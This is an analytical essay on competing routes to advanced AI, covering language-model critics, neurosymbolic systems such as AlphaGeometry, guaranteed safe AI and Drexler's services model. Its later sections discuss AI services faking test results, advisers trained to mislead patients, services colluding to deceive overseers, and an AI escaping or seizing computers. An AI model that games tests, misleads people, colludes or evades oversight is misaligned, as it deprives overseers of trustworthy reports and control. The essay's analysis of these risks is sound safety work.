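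Sutton's remaining objection comes from the history of AI. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods that take advantage of more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Language models are an awkward case for this argument, since they use enormous amounts of computing power to absorb human knowledge. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that nothing in principle prevents this, but in practice people who start from human knowledge become attached to it and lose to those who don't.

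He and Javed think the same thing is happening with synthetic data, the artificial examples that companies generate when they run short of human text, because people still have to decide which examples are good. Javed imagines a drone that navigates by echolocation. Engineers would need to understand the problem before they could generate suitable data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for them. His interviewer answered that many newer self-driving companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed said that this took large teams of engineers, who had to correct the simulator whenever it differed from real roads.

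This history is a reason to watch systems that learn from experience, but we can't tell from it whether a mixed system will fail. The distinction between the two approaches is also becoming less useful. If Astra's breadth still comes mainly from text, it is a language model under the rule that names a route after its main source of general ability. LeCun could reply that a system which searches among its own answers isn't a pure language model. Astra's results then wouldn't count against the ceiling claim, but the claim would be about systems that the leading companies have already moved beyond.

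A fairer test of the critics is what they predict about the companies' best systems, whatever the method. LeCun said at Brown that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. If a system descended from today's language models did most human work well before 2031, including work that requires lasting learning, he would have been wrong however the terms were defined.

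### What did the 2025 survey ask?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey about the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The wording covered current approaches in general, not language models in particular. Respondents could have chosen "unlikely" because they thought larger language models needed one extra component, such as a better memory, or because they thought all of deep learning was a mistake. It is also unclear whether "scaling up" included more reinforcement learning or only larger models and more data. The result shows wide support in 2025 for a version of the ceiling claim but doesn't support the diversion claim. It also predates the results of 2026, which may have changed some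 minds.

### Has the money gone down the wrong road?

Critics who say language models divert money from other routes to advanced AI are right about the shares of funding. Quartz describes world models as a "side bet" and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are spending tens of billions of dollars on scaling language models. AMI Labs' billion is small by comparison. But the critics' claim also requires that spending the money on other routes would have produced faster progress towards human-level AI, which is much harder to show.

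Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He blamed the rush into language models and the secrecy that came with it, as leading laboratories stopped publishing their methods. He said that in 2015 or 2016 a thousandth as many people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. He didn't explain how he arrived at his estimate of the delay. Laboratories might also have become secretive about any other approach that became valuable enough, and world-model companies have started keeping secrets too.

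Javed offers a more convincing mechanism. A new kind of learning algorithm will probably perform worse than the established one at first, just as a factory that changes its machinery loses output for a while. A company whose customers compare its model with a rival's every month can't easily accept such a drop. This pressure matters less to a company that can afford separate teams. Google DeepMind, for example, has kept working on world models alongside its language models.

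The boom has also brought money to the alternatives. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, gave up his executive role to do AI research after reading a 2022 paper on how language models reason step by step. His research led him back to Chollet's puzzles, which he had first come across during the Covid pandemic, and in 2024 he and Chollet launched a prize of more than $1 million for new ideas. Investors put a billion dollars each into AMI Labs and World Labs, and they might have invested less if language models had never become popular. The alternatives may therefore have a smaller share of AI funding but more money than they would have had without the boom.

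### What should scenario writers infer?

If the ceiling claim is true, writers can't predict when advanced AI will arrive by extrapolating from the progress of language models. They need to estimate both when these models will level off and when something else will overtake them. The years between could still bring upheaval, because a model that stops short of human level overall may be excellent at mathematics and software. It could transform office work while robots remained clumsy, and it could help researchers find its replacement. A plateau in test scores would be poor evidence that advanced AI was far away, particularly if Byrnes is right that its successor would need little computing power.

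If language models are instead one component of advanced AI, the companies with leading models would already own a large part of the finished system and could buy or copy the rest. Progress might then be sudden. For example, a method for continual learning could let a model already trained in medicine, law and programming improve with every case it handled.

Writers who accept the component claim should also say which part is missing, because the answer affects safety. If the missing part is continual learning, copies of one model would diverge as they worked for different customers, and a regulator who had tested one copy would know less and less about the others. If it is a planner with a world model, someone has to choose the planner's objective, a problem Byrnes thinks LeCun has not solved.

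If the diversion claim is true, slow progress on other routes is weak evidence of how hard they are, because few people have tried them with large budgets. A scenario could begin with a collapse in language-model investment that frees thousands of researchers and several huge data centres for other work. Progress on other routes might then speed up just as the public decided that AI had failed. But investors could also abandon the whole field, as they have before. When Sutton moved to Alberta in 2003 to work on reinforcement learning, AI was in one of its winters, with little money for any route.

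## What would a neurosymbolic route change?

If language models are only one component of advanced AI, symbolic reasoning is one of the oldest candidates for another. Engineers have several ways to combine a neural network with a symbolic program, which applies exact rules as a calculator does.

A network can propose steps while a symbolic engine works out what follows from them or checks that they are valid. Google DeepMind's mathematics programs work this way. A network can also write a program that an ordinary computer then runs. *ReaComp* (Naik, 2026) describes how to turn the written reasoning of language models into small symbolic solvers, which can handle many similar tasks without the model. Engineers can also build rules into the network or its training. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an off-road vehicle whose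 networks estimate physical quantities while equations enforce conservation laws. The equations supply knowledge the networks would otherwise have to learn, so the system needs fewer parameters and less training time.

### How AlphaGeometry proved a theorem

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine starts with the facts in a problem and applies a fixed list of rules until it can derive nothing new. It can't solve many competition problems alone because their proofs need a point that isn't in the original diagram. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that pure deduction can't introduce new objects. A language model therefore suggests a point, the engine derives everything it can from the enlarged diagram, and the cycle repeats until the engine reaches the goal.

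*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. In a triangle ABC, I is the centre of the inner circle, which touches all three sides. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. X and Y lie on BC, placed so that a line through X parallel to AC and a line through Y parallel to AB both touch the inner circle. The task is to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees.

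A human contestant would probably use trigonometry or complex numbers, because the midpoints have no simple relation to the other angles. The language model added a point E on the line BI so that AEB is a right angle.

1. L is the midpoint of the longest side of the right-angled triangle AEB, so it is equally far from A and E.
2. Triangle ALE therefore has two equal sides, and it has the same shape as triangle IPC. Triangle ABE also has the same shape as triangle YBI.
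3. From the ratios between the sides of these triangles, the engine shows that AKI has the same shape as BPY, and ALI the same shape as CPX.
4. The line AI divides the angle KIL into two parts, which equal the angles at Y and X in triangle PXY. The remaining angle of that triangle is YPX, and the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.

The language model contributed only point E, and it didn't have to justify the choice. A useless point would have wasted some time but could not have made the proof wrong. The engine also produced the model's training data by deriving facts from random diagrams and tracing back which points each fact needed. This yielded about 300 million theorems without any human proofs.

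Chervonyi and colleagues tested the second version, AlphaGeometry2, on the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they wrote as 50 formal problems.

| System | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, a language model | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry2's engine alone | 16 |
| First AlphaGeometry | 27 |
| Average human gold medallist | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 42 |

The symbolic side may deserve more credit than the table suggests. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) revived an old algebraic technique and tested it on an easier set of 30 problems. A symbolic system that included the technique solved 21 of them without any neural network, compared with 25 for the first AlphaGeometry.

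AlphaProof, a companion program, works on other branches of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. It combines a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, the game-playing program. Its developers used another language model to translate ordinary problems into Lean, producing 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and trained on its successes. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents Lean as a remedy for AI systems' inability to guarantee that their answers are correct.

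At the 2024 IMO, the two programs together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. But people had translated the problems by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither program solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

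### Do reliable rules need symbols?

Marcus argues that neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at applying a rule to cases unlike those they learned from. An explicit rule doesn't have this weakness. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A few lines of code can solve it for any number of discs n, in

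2^n − 1

moves, which is 7 moves for three discs and 15 for four. A network that has practised on three may have learned a sequence of moves without the rule behind it.

Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a 2026 robot experiment at Tufts University. A system that combined a neural network with a symbolic planner solved a three-block puzzle in 95 per cent of attempts, compared with 34 per cent for the best vision-language-action model. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had seen, the hybrid succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the vision-language-action models never did. The hybrid also used about a hundredth of the energy. This is strong evidence for symbolic planning when the rules are few and exact, but tasks such as cleaning a stranger's kitchen have no such list of rules.

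The standard objection is Sutton's "bitter lesson", that more computing power eventually beats built-in human knowledge, as it did in chess, Go and speech recognition. On this view, a hand-built symbolic engine helps a system early on but eventually limits it. AlphaGeometry2's eight failures give this some support. Six were problems its formal language couldn't express, such as those with inequalities. The other two called for advanced techniques that nobody had programmed into the engine, though a much longer search might have solved them without those techniques.

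But symbolic methods don't have to depend on handwritten knowledge. Sutton's essay names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power, and symbolic programs have always relied on search. AlphaGeometry2 solved 2 of the 26 problems that needed extra points when it made one guess at those points and did no search. It solved 9 with 32 varied guesses, and searching through many more sequences of guesses raised the total much further. A new engine also cut the time for a set of deductions from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds, so the same computers could explore more possibilities. The bitter lesson is therefore a poor argument against symbols that a machine finds for itself, although it is a good one against rules that people have to write one at a time.

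### Programs as a way of learning

Program synthesis tries to find such symbols automatically. A developer gives the system a few inputs with their correct outputs, and it searches for a program that turns each input into its output. If 2 becomes 5 and 3 becomes 7, a short program that fits is "double the number and add one". This program works as well for a million as it does for 3. But another program could fit the same two examples, so these systems usually choose the shortest.

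Searching for a program is difficult because there are so many possible ones. A ten-step program with 50 building blocks to choose from at each step has 50^10 possible versions, or about 10^17. If a network could narrow each step to three likely blocks, only 3^10, or 59,049, would remain. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes Chollet's proposed system, which uses a network in this way. A symbolic search assembles the suggested blocks into a program, and the system adds useful new blocks to a library. A task that once took ten steps might later take two, because the library would already contain most of the solution.

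Chollet and Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to build this. Y Combinator's *Ndea* gives its team size as 15 and its aim as using AGI to speed up science. In recruitment text reposted by Zero G Talent, Ndea compares program synthesis in 2025 with deep learning around 2012. It says that the leading AI companies are also exploring the technique but mostly expect it to be a small component, while Ndea considers it as important as deep learning. In April 2026 Ndea announced that it was working on "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", which it calls Symbolic Descent.

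Ndea has few public results so far. One of its researchers, Clément Bonnet, co-wrote *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a practical weakness of the approach. People usually have to design the language in which the system writes its programs, and a language designed for one subject may be useless in another. The paper explores languages that a neural network interprets. This is a sensible answer to the bitter lesson, but the research is early and gives up some of the exactness that makes symbols attractive.

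Outside the company, Case and Danger ran a cheaper experiment. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes their program searcher, which has no neural network. It solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for about $0.000035 each, and did better when combined with a neural system. The result shows that symbolic search can deal with some unfamiliar problems at almost no cost, though Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

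### Vindicated or absorbed?

Language models now write code, run it and correct it, and some write proofs that software checks. Marcus regards this as a victory for neurosymbolic AI. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he cites leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The central file contains 3,167 lines of conventional code, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He argues that Anthropic wrote it because a language model alone was too erratic for the job.

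The neurosymbolic claim has held up well if it was that networks would need exact software around them to be reliable. But Claude Code gets its breadth from its language model. With a cruder version of that file, it would presumably make more mistakes but could still work in dozens of programming languages, whereas the file would be nearly useless with a crude language model. A reader of Marcus's essay also pointed out that OpenAI had put simple text-matching filters around GPT-3. If such additions were enough to make a system neurosymbolic, almost every commercial chatbot would qualify and the term would mean very little.

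Many neurosymbolic researchers wanted more than this and expected explicit symbols to do much of the reasoning. By that standard, language models have adopted the neurosymbolic idea without its symbolic machinery. Chollet, whom Willison quotes, called o3 a form of "deep learning-guided program search". But the "programs" it searches are passages of ordinary language, and no interpreter guarantees what each step will do.

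Chervonyi and colleagues found signs of the same shift in their own system. When they had its language models write complete proofs without the engine, the models finished none, but most of the steps were valid or at least correct. Training the models in plain English also worked as well as training them in the formal language. The researchers concluded that language models might eventually manage without such tools, but they expect the tools to remain essential until models are faster and no longer hallucinate. Language models have since reached gold-medal standard at the IMO, as Patel pointed out to Sutton.

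### Who would gain?

Belova and colleagues propose a different use of symbols, in which a society of small specialist models would replace one giant model. For example, a small general model might divide a question about a new drug between a biochemistry model and a legal model. Each specialist would learn from explicit knowledge about its field, such as a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked statements like "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". Software can create a question by following several links in a row, so the developers know the right chain of reasoning in advance.

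In one experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters was trained on medical questions that needed up to three links in the graph. It then answered questions that needed four or five, and beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest tasks. The test favoured the small model because the questions had the same structure as its training. A patient whose illness the graph described badly would be a harder case. Specialist models like this one are still language models, so this would be a neurosymbolic route only if the symbolic knowledge supplied much of their ability.

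A neurosymbolic route would make good formal knowledge more valuable and huge collections of web text less so. Hospitals, law firms and engineering companies hold records that never reach the open web, and could train specialist systems on them without sharing the records. They would also need experts to decide what the terms mean and which relations are allowed. Automatic translation reduces this work but doesn't yet replace it. Even in geometry, *NL2AGBench* (2026) describes translating ordinary language into a form the solver can use as a key bottleneck. Google's Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems that AlphaGeometry2's language can express.

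Whoever maintained a widely used verifier or knowledge graph would have considerable influence, since an error in it could spread to every system that relied on it. Lean is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but a company might keep its graph of drug interactions secret.

Small models would also let smaller developers compete. Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA que habría sido construido* (2026) describes Flint, a programming model that runs on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory. The start-up Recursive says a small team built it in under four months, with another AI system doing most of the design. By the company's own measurements, it solves 55 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Flint is a language model, so it supports the case for small specialised models more than the case for symbolic methods. Recursive had also raised $650 million, a sum few small developers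 can raise.

Progress would be very uneven. A system can use an automatic checker to test its proofs and programs thousands of times an hour, but nobody can run a similar check on a peace treaty or a child's education. Belova and colleagues observe that rapid progress has already concentrated in fields with automatic verification. A neurosymbolic breakthrough could therefore transform mathematics, chip design and software while leaving politics and care work largely unchanged. Governments, for example, might get help designing weapons before they get help agreeing on how to control them.

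One sign of this route would be a developer replacing the network in its system with a much smaller one and keeping nearly all of the ability. Another would be reliable automatic translation of problems in medicine or engineering into formal language, since a shortage of formal problems confines these systems to a few subjects. High test scores alone would give little warning, because they might come mostly from a language model.

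### Could an AI come with a guarantee?

People can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Even a hostile superintelligence couldn't get a false theorem past a correct proof checker, and the checker can be a small program that people understand. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which would extend this advantage to AI that acts in the world. It requires a world model, a formal specification of which effects of the AI's actions are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

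Suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a person while it is moving. It travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then slows by 4 metres per second each second, so it needs 0.7 metres and 0.6 seconds to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 0.9 metres in that time, so the robot must begin to stop when the person is at least 1.6 metres away. A verifier could prove that the robot's controller always does this.

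The proof depends on nobody moving faster than 1.5 metres a second. A child running at 4 metres a second would cover 2.4 metres before the robot stopped, so it would have to brake at 3.1 metres. In general, if the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most ε in the world model, and the model's probabilities are wrong by at most δ, then

actual probability of harm ≤ ε + δ.

If the proven limit is one in a million and the model error is one in a thousand, the real guarantee is only about one in a thousand. More computing power for the verifier would not improve it. The designers could require the proof to hold for every plausible walking speed, but the robot would then stop 3.1 metres from every adult, which may make it useless in a narrow aisle.

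The robot also has to recognise people. "Person" is a precise symbol in the specification, but a neural network has to classify the shape under a tarpaulin as a person or not. If the network misses a person, the controller can follow its proven rule perfectly and still run them over. A proof of safety would have to cover the network's performance on every possible image of a person, and nobody has formally defined that set.

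Harm is harder to specify than collision. The robot could injure someone without touching them by blocking a fire exit or stacking a heavy box badly. Designers could add rules for both, but they couldn't list all the ways an AI with wider abilities could cause harm. A general rule such as "do not make anyone worse off" would forbid almost everything, including winning a contract from a competitor. AlphaGeometry's formal language began with nine basic relations, such as "these points lie on one line", and even its extended version couldn't express 12 per cent of the IMO problems. Ethics and medicine have no comparable short list of basic relations. The designers of Byrnes's learner would have similar difficulty specifying its reward function.

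Supporters can reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, and this is persuasive for software. Engineers can state exactly that a program must never read another user's files, then let an untrusted AI write the program and a proof that it obeys this rule. This could close many of the security holes that a hostile AI might use to escape or seize computers. It would not stop an AI from persuading an employee to hand over a password, unless the world model also included the employee.

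## What if advanced AI arrives as many services instead of one agent?

An engineer can split one job between two systems by having an untrusted AI write a program and a separate proof checker test it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extends this division to all work. Drexler argues that AI could do every task people want done, far better than people can, without any single machine that has all the abilities and pursues its own plans. He was arguing against the common view at the time that an AI would rewrite its own code, get better at rewriting it, and soon become one agent more powerful than the rest of the world.

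### What makes something a service?

Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI that does a limited job with limited time and resources. A superb translator of news reports, for example, would need to know history, psychology and engineering, but its task would start when a text arrives and end when it delivers the translation. It might use a deep knowledge of politics to choose the right word for a coup, but its task would give it no reason to intervene in politics.

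Drexler expects competition to keep services focused. Developers want good results at low cost, so training penalises any computation that doesn't help with the task. Well-optimised components, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is a good argument against elaborate secret planning, which takes a lot of computation, but a poor one against cheating, which often takes less computation than doing the job. Faking test results, an example of specification gaming, saves a service computation, so pressure for efficiency could encourage it.

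A service also doesn't have to learn while it works. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems, and software can likewise work without changing after release. A fleet of self-driving cars can send its driving data to a central developer, who trains a new version, tests it and sends it to every car. The cars improve only when they receive a new version, so the version on the road is the one the developer tested. Byrnes's brain-like learner keeps changing as it works, so it may no longer match the version its developer tested.

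### How can AI improve without rewriting itself?

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides from a workshop in Puerto Rico, Drexler (2019) argues that the research and development that produces AI is a collection of tasks. Because AI automates tasks, it will automate more and more of this work, including developing new services. The resulting collection of services would have general intelligence in the sense that it could acquire any ability its customers asked for, even if no system in it had more than a few abilities.

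AI development includes designing networks, choosing training settings, building tests and designing chips. By 2019, programs could already search for better network designs, although people had to define which designs to search. Suppose one service finds a better training method, and a second uses it to train a better chip designer. The new chips then make the first service faster. The services can keep improving one another in this way without any of them changing its own code. In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler describes this as the technology base advancing at AI speed.

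The pace depends heavily on how much of the work people still do. Amdahl's law, a standard formula from computing, gives the overall gain when AI does a share f of the work s times faster than people and the tasks follow one another:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

The table assumes that AI does its share 100 times faster.

| Share of research that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
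| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the pace, and automating the last hundredth doubles it again. Steady, piecemeal automation could therefore cause a sudden acceleration near the end, so a world of services could have a sharp takeoff too. Drexler accepts that progress could become extremely fast, but he disagrees with the older scenarios about where the improvement happens.

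### A cancer drug, task by task

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that it is hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one task for one system. His report describes how AI services could divide up biomedical research and engineering design. A hypothetical case, in which a hospital group wants a drug for pancreatic cancer, shows how research and design might fit together.

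1. A conversational service asks doctors what they need. They want a tablet that shrinks tumours and doesn't damage the liver.
2. Another service turns this into a technical specification, with a target protein, a safe dose and a maximum price.
3. Design services propose a million molecules. Simulators score them, and the designers alter the best thousand and try again. A shared library keeps useful fragments for later projects.
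4. A laboratory service makes the 20 best candidates and tests them in cells and animals.
5. Critic services, which score well only when they find faults, search the results for side effects and errors.
6. People decide whether to begin human trials, because the law requires it and because the choice involves risks to patients.

If the project needs an ability that no service has, such as predicting whether the drug reaches an unborn child, a development service gathers data and trains a new model. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles, with gaps where someone still has to build a service. Software represents each request as a list of numbers, as a JEPA does with a segment of video, and sends it to the service with the most similar numbers.

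Dividing the work among services offers several ways to limit what each system can do. The design service doesn't need patient records or access to the hospital's bank account, and it can't pass on information it never received. Supervisors can also watch which services call which. Drexler gives the example of a system that organises food production. Supervisors would expect it to use services for cooking and delivery, but a request for help making neurotoxins should set off an alarm.

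A service that only gives advice could still manipulate people. Suppose a treatment adds ten months of life on average. A frank description persuades half of the patients to take it, while a misleading one persuades 90 per cent. The average benefit per patient is

P(patient accepts) × (benefit if the patient accepts),

which is 5 months with the frank description and 9 with the misleading one. Developers who train the adviser to maximise this product are teaching it to mislead. Drexler would train it only on the second factor, which is 10 months either way, so the adviser would gain nothing by exaggerating. He concedes that the market may not reward this restraint. A company that earns a fee for every patient who accepts has a reason to train for the whole product.

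### What happens when there is no machine to contain?

Drexler thinks the real problem will rarely be the one common in older scenarios, where humans guard a dangerous AI in a sealed computer, because the AI outside will be more capable in total than any one system inside. A government would have to regulate a market with many sellers and millions of buyers, which would be more like controlling dangerous chemicals than guarding a laboratory.

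Even with many providers, power might not be widely shared. A company that used its private tools to build better ones might leave its competitors far behind and come to own most of the important services without ever building an independent agent. Drexler considers his model compatible with both concentrated and widely shared power. He notes that centralisation could make control easier, while dividing complementary abilities between organisations could lead them to depend on one another and be more open.

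The main danger in this world comes from customers. A service that can design a drug can probably design a poison, and a state can use engineering services to build weapons. Other services might harm people who welcome them, as addictive games do. Dividing the work can also hide a criminal's purpose. Someone who wanted a toxin could buy the design of one ingredient from each of ten companies, and only someone who could see all ten orders could spot the suspicious pattern. Drexler's alarm therefore works well inside one company but would need far-reaching surveillance to work across a whole market.

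He also expects somebody to build a self-improving general agent eventually, unless others actively prevent it, since people have long wanted to and good development services would make it easier. He proposes preparing defences first. Teams of AI services would attack and defend simulated targets, with the attackers given every advantage of skill and surprise. Governments would then install the defences that survived, supply them with far more resources than any likely attacker could gather, and monitor anyone who might be building up dangerous physical capabilities. Even a superintelligent agent might then have no decisive advantage, because it would face opponents of similar ability with much more hardware. The plan does not specify who would control such a powerful security system, and it works only if advanced services arrive before advanced agents do.

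### Would customers prefer an agent?

Drexler claims that general, self-improving agents offer "no compelling value", because customers want a car driven or a theorem proved, and services can do both. This is persuasive for tasks that someone can describe in advance, but many people would also like to hand over deciding which tasks need doing. The owner of a small shop may want to tell one system to make the shop profitable and then leave it unsupervised, rather than use separate services for prices, stock and advertising.

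Drexler could answer that a coordinating service would provide this. He allows that a full set of services would include one that gives access to all the others through a single interface, and that customers might see little difference between that service and a well-behaved general agent. The remaining difference is that separate components inside the system do bounded work that people can inspect. This difference becomes small if the coordinator has an open-ended goal, remembers everything and can spend money without asking.

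Speed is another reason to prefer an agent. In a cyberattack, a system that sees the whole situation and acts at once may beat a chain of services that waits for human approval. Drexler agrees that people will give up control of fast, tactical decisions, such as firing defensive missiles or trading shares, but he expects leaders to keep control of strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed. The United States has taken decades to plan and revise its nuclear strategy, even though that strategy allows for a response within minutes. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options and leave the choice to a person.

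The argument is convincing for a president choosing a nuclear policy, but less so for a company that makes 10,000 small decisions a day about prices, hiring and loans. No single decision looks strategic, so managers may automate each one for good reasons and find that the automated decisions have together set the company's direction. Human leaders could then keep their formal authority but have little left to decide.

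### One general model or thousands of narrow ones?

In 2019 Drexler wrote that "generality is a challenge, not a default". Networks that recognised faces couldn't play Go, and he expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover all human knowledge. He also pointed to a 2017 translation network that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. One component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of these experts, which specialised in different features of language during training without being programmed to. If a task as narrow as translation led to a division of labour, broader work should lead to more of it.

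OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. Developers soon learned to train one large foundation model on very broad data and adapt it cheaply to many tasks. Critics later argued that the report had missed this possibility, and that it changes the economics of automation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company wants to automate 1,000 kinds of job. Building a separate system for each at $100 million would cost $100 billion, and the company would probably start with the most profitable jobs and add others over many years. A foundation model might cost $5 billion, plus $1 million to adapt it to each job, for a total of $6 billion. The company would have automated almost nothing after spending the first $5 billion, but could then automate all 1,000 jobs for another $1 billion.

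Foundation models therefore make a gradual spread of automation less likely and favour the few companies that can afford the initial training. Services that look independent may also be built on the same foundation model. Suppose three critics check the cancer drug, and each misses one dangerous drug in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous drug in 1,000 gets past all three. If they are copies of one model and miss the same drugs, one in ten still gets through.

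In a 2023 review of his own report, Drexler replied that generality makes specialisation easier. One language model can act as a translator, a tutor or a critic, depending on its instructions and additional training, and companies still have a reason to make small, specialised versions because they cost less to run. So a few underlying models can support many services.

This preserves his description of how companies would organise AI, but it weakens part of his case for safety. A translation service built from scratch in 2019 couldn't have planned a burglary. One built on a general model may be able to, and only its training and instructions keep it to translation. Developers can still limit its memory, its access to other systems and its running time, but they can no longer rely on it being unable to do other tasks.

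### Could the services add up to one agent?

Economists often describe a rational agent as one that maximises a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Drexler argues that a group of such agents need not behave like one large agent. A classic voting problem shows why. Three services vote on whether a hospital should buy scanners (S), hire nurses (N) or build a clinic (C).

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
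|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | S | N | C |
| Staffing | N | C | S |
| Budgeting | C | S | N |

The group has no consistent aims, even though each service does. One majority of services prefers scanners to nurses, another prefers nurses to a clinic, and a third prefers a clinic to scanners. A utility function for the group would have to give scanners a higher number than nurses, nurses a higher number than a clinic, and a clinic a higher number than scanners, which is impossible.

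The example proves that a set of services *can* lack a single goal, but not that a real set would. Companies are full of people with conflicting aims, yet most companies pursue profit fairly consistently, partly because the others go bankrupt. Selection could push services toward a common goal in the same way. For example, one service might choose advertisements, a second recommend videos and a third offer loans, while their owner keeps whichever versions earn the most. After many rounds, the three might become very good at finding lonely people, keeping them online and lending them money, even though no service had that aim and no engineer planned it.

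Drexler acknowledges this danger. He sees no sharp boundary between agents and other systems, and he asks researchers to study when linked services might start to behave like an agent. He is more confident that people can stop services from deliberately working together to deceive them. He thinks collusion needs unusual conditions and is easy to disrupt by using systems that differ in their knowledge and training and compete to expose one another's mistakes. In his 2023 review he added that the critics should have no memory of earlier rounds, which makes it hard for them to form a tacit agreement with the systems they judge. A company can meet these conditions, but it is cheaper to run many copies of the best available model and more convenient to let them share messages and a memory.

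### What would give warning?

Drexler calls the automation of AI research a leading indicator of faster progress, but outsiders have little reliable information about it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that existing evidence, including scores on current tests, is not enough to measure or forecast the trend. Almost all the useful information depends on what companies choose to publish. Some governments now require developers of leading models to disclose more, but CSET found that these early rules don't focus on automated research.

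The best measure of how much AI speeds up research would be the work that people still do. A company whose AI writes most of its code may not be doing research much faster, because people may still spend weeks choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A regulator could ask how many hours of human work a typical experiment takes, and which steps have recently stopped needing any. By the arithmetic above, a fall in the human share from 2 per cent to 1 would matter far more than a fall from 52 to 51.

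The removal of human checkpoints would be another sign. Suppose AI can run a full research cycle in an hour, but a person needs a day to check the result before the next cycle starts. Each cycle then takes 25 hours, and a laboratory that dropped the check could work 25 times faster. Drexler addresses this by distinguishing participation from guidance and monitoring. Participation means approving each step, which causes delay. People can guide the research by setting its goals, and monitor it for trouble, while it continues.

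That removes the delay, but the checks then come late. In the day it takes someone to find a fault in the first cycle, the laboratory completes 24 more, and all of them may build on the fault. Drexler thinks this is acceptable in basic research, because a new training algorithm has no direct effect on the world until someone uses it in a product. His argument depends on the research systems being unable to act outside the laboratory. A research agent with internet access and a budget for renting computers can act outside it, so it needs the stricter supervision he would apply to products.

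### Has a services world arrived?

In 2023 Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected. He conceded that language models show one system can have a very broad range of abilities, which weakened his claim that general agents would be harder to build than services. He also conceded that language models suggest general agents may be easier to reach than he had thought, and he now considered their development likely. He was not reassured that a language model has no goals of its own, because it can readily play the part of an agent that does.

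His revised proposal, the open agency model, gives AI systems stable roles, such as proposing, criticising and carrying out plans, and leaves people to choose between the plans. He expected customer-facing services to become practical equivalents of well-behaved general agents, but with parts that people could monitor and replace. He thought the greatest threat would come from irresponsible, power-hungry or malicious people.

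Several developments in 2026 look like the process Drexler described. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which would be a case of one AI system developing another without changing itself. Recursive says its small programming model, Flint, was also developed this way. Cursor's large batch updates, based on data from many users, are much like those for Drexler's fleet of cars. But Sol is a single general model, whereas Drexler imagined specialists that each did a small part of the development work. Programming agents such as Claude Code also combine features of a service and a single agent. Customers buy them as a service, but inside, a general model chooses each step, calls tools and continues until the task is finished.

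The separation between learning and use may be the next part of Drexler's model to fail. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports that Google is looking into models that keep learning after training, "out in the wild", as Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis put it. It also mentions OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios treats both as examples of recursive self-improvement, but an automated researcher could still work as Drexler predicted, producing fixed models that people test before release. A model that keeps learning in use would end the separation, because it would change after its tests.

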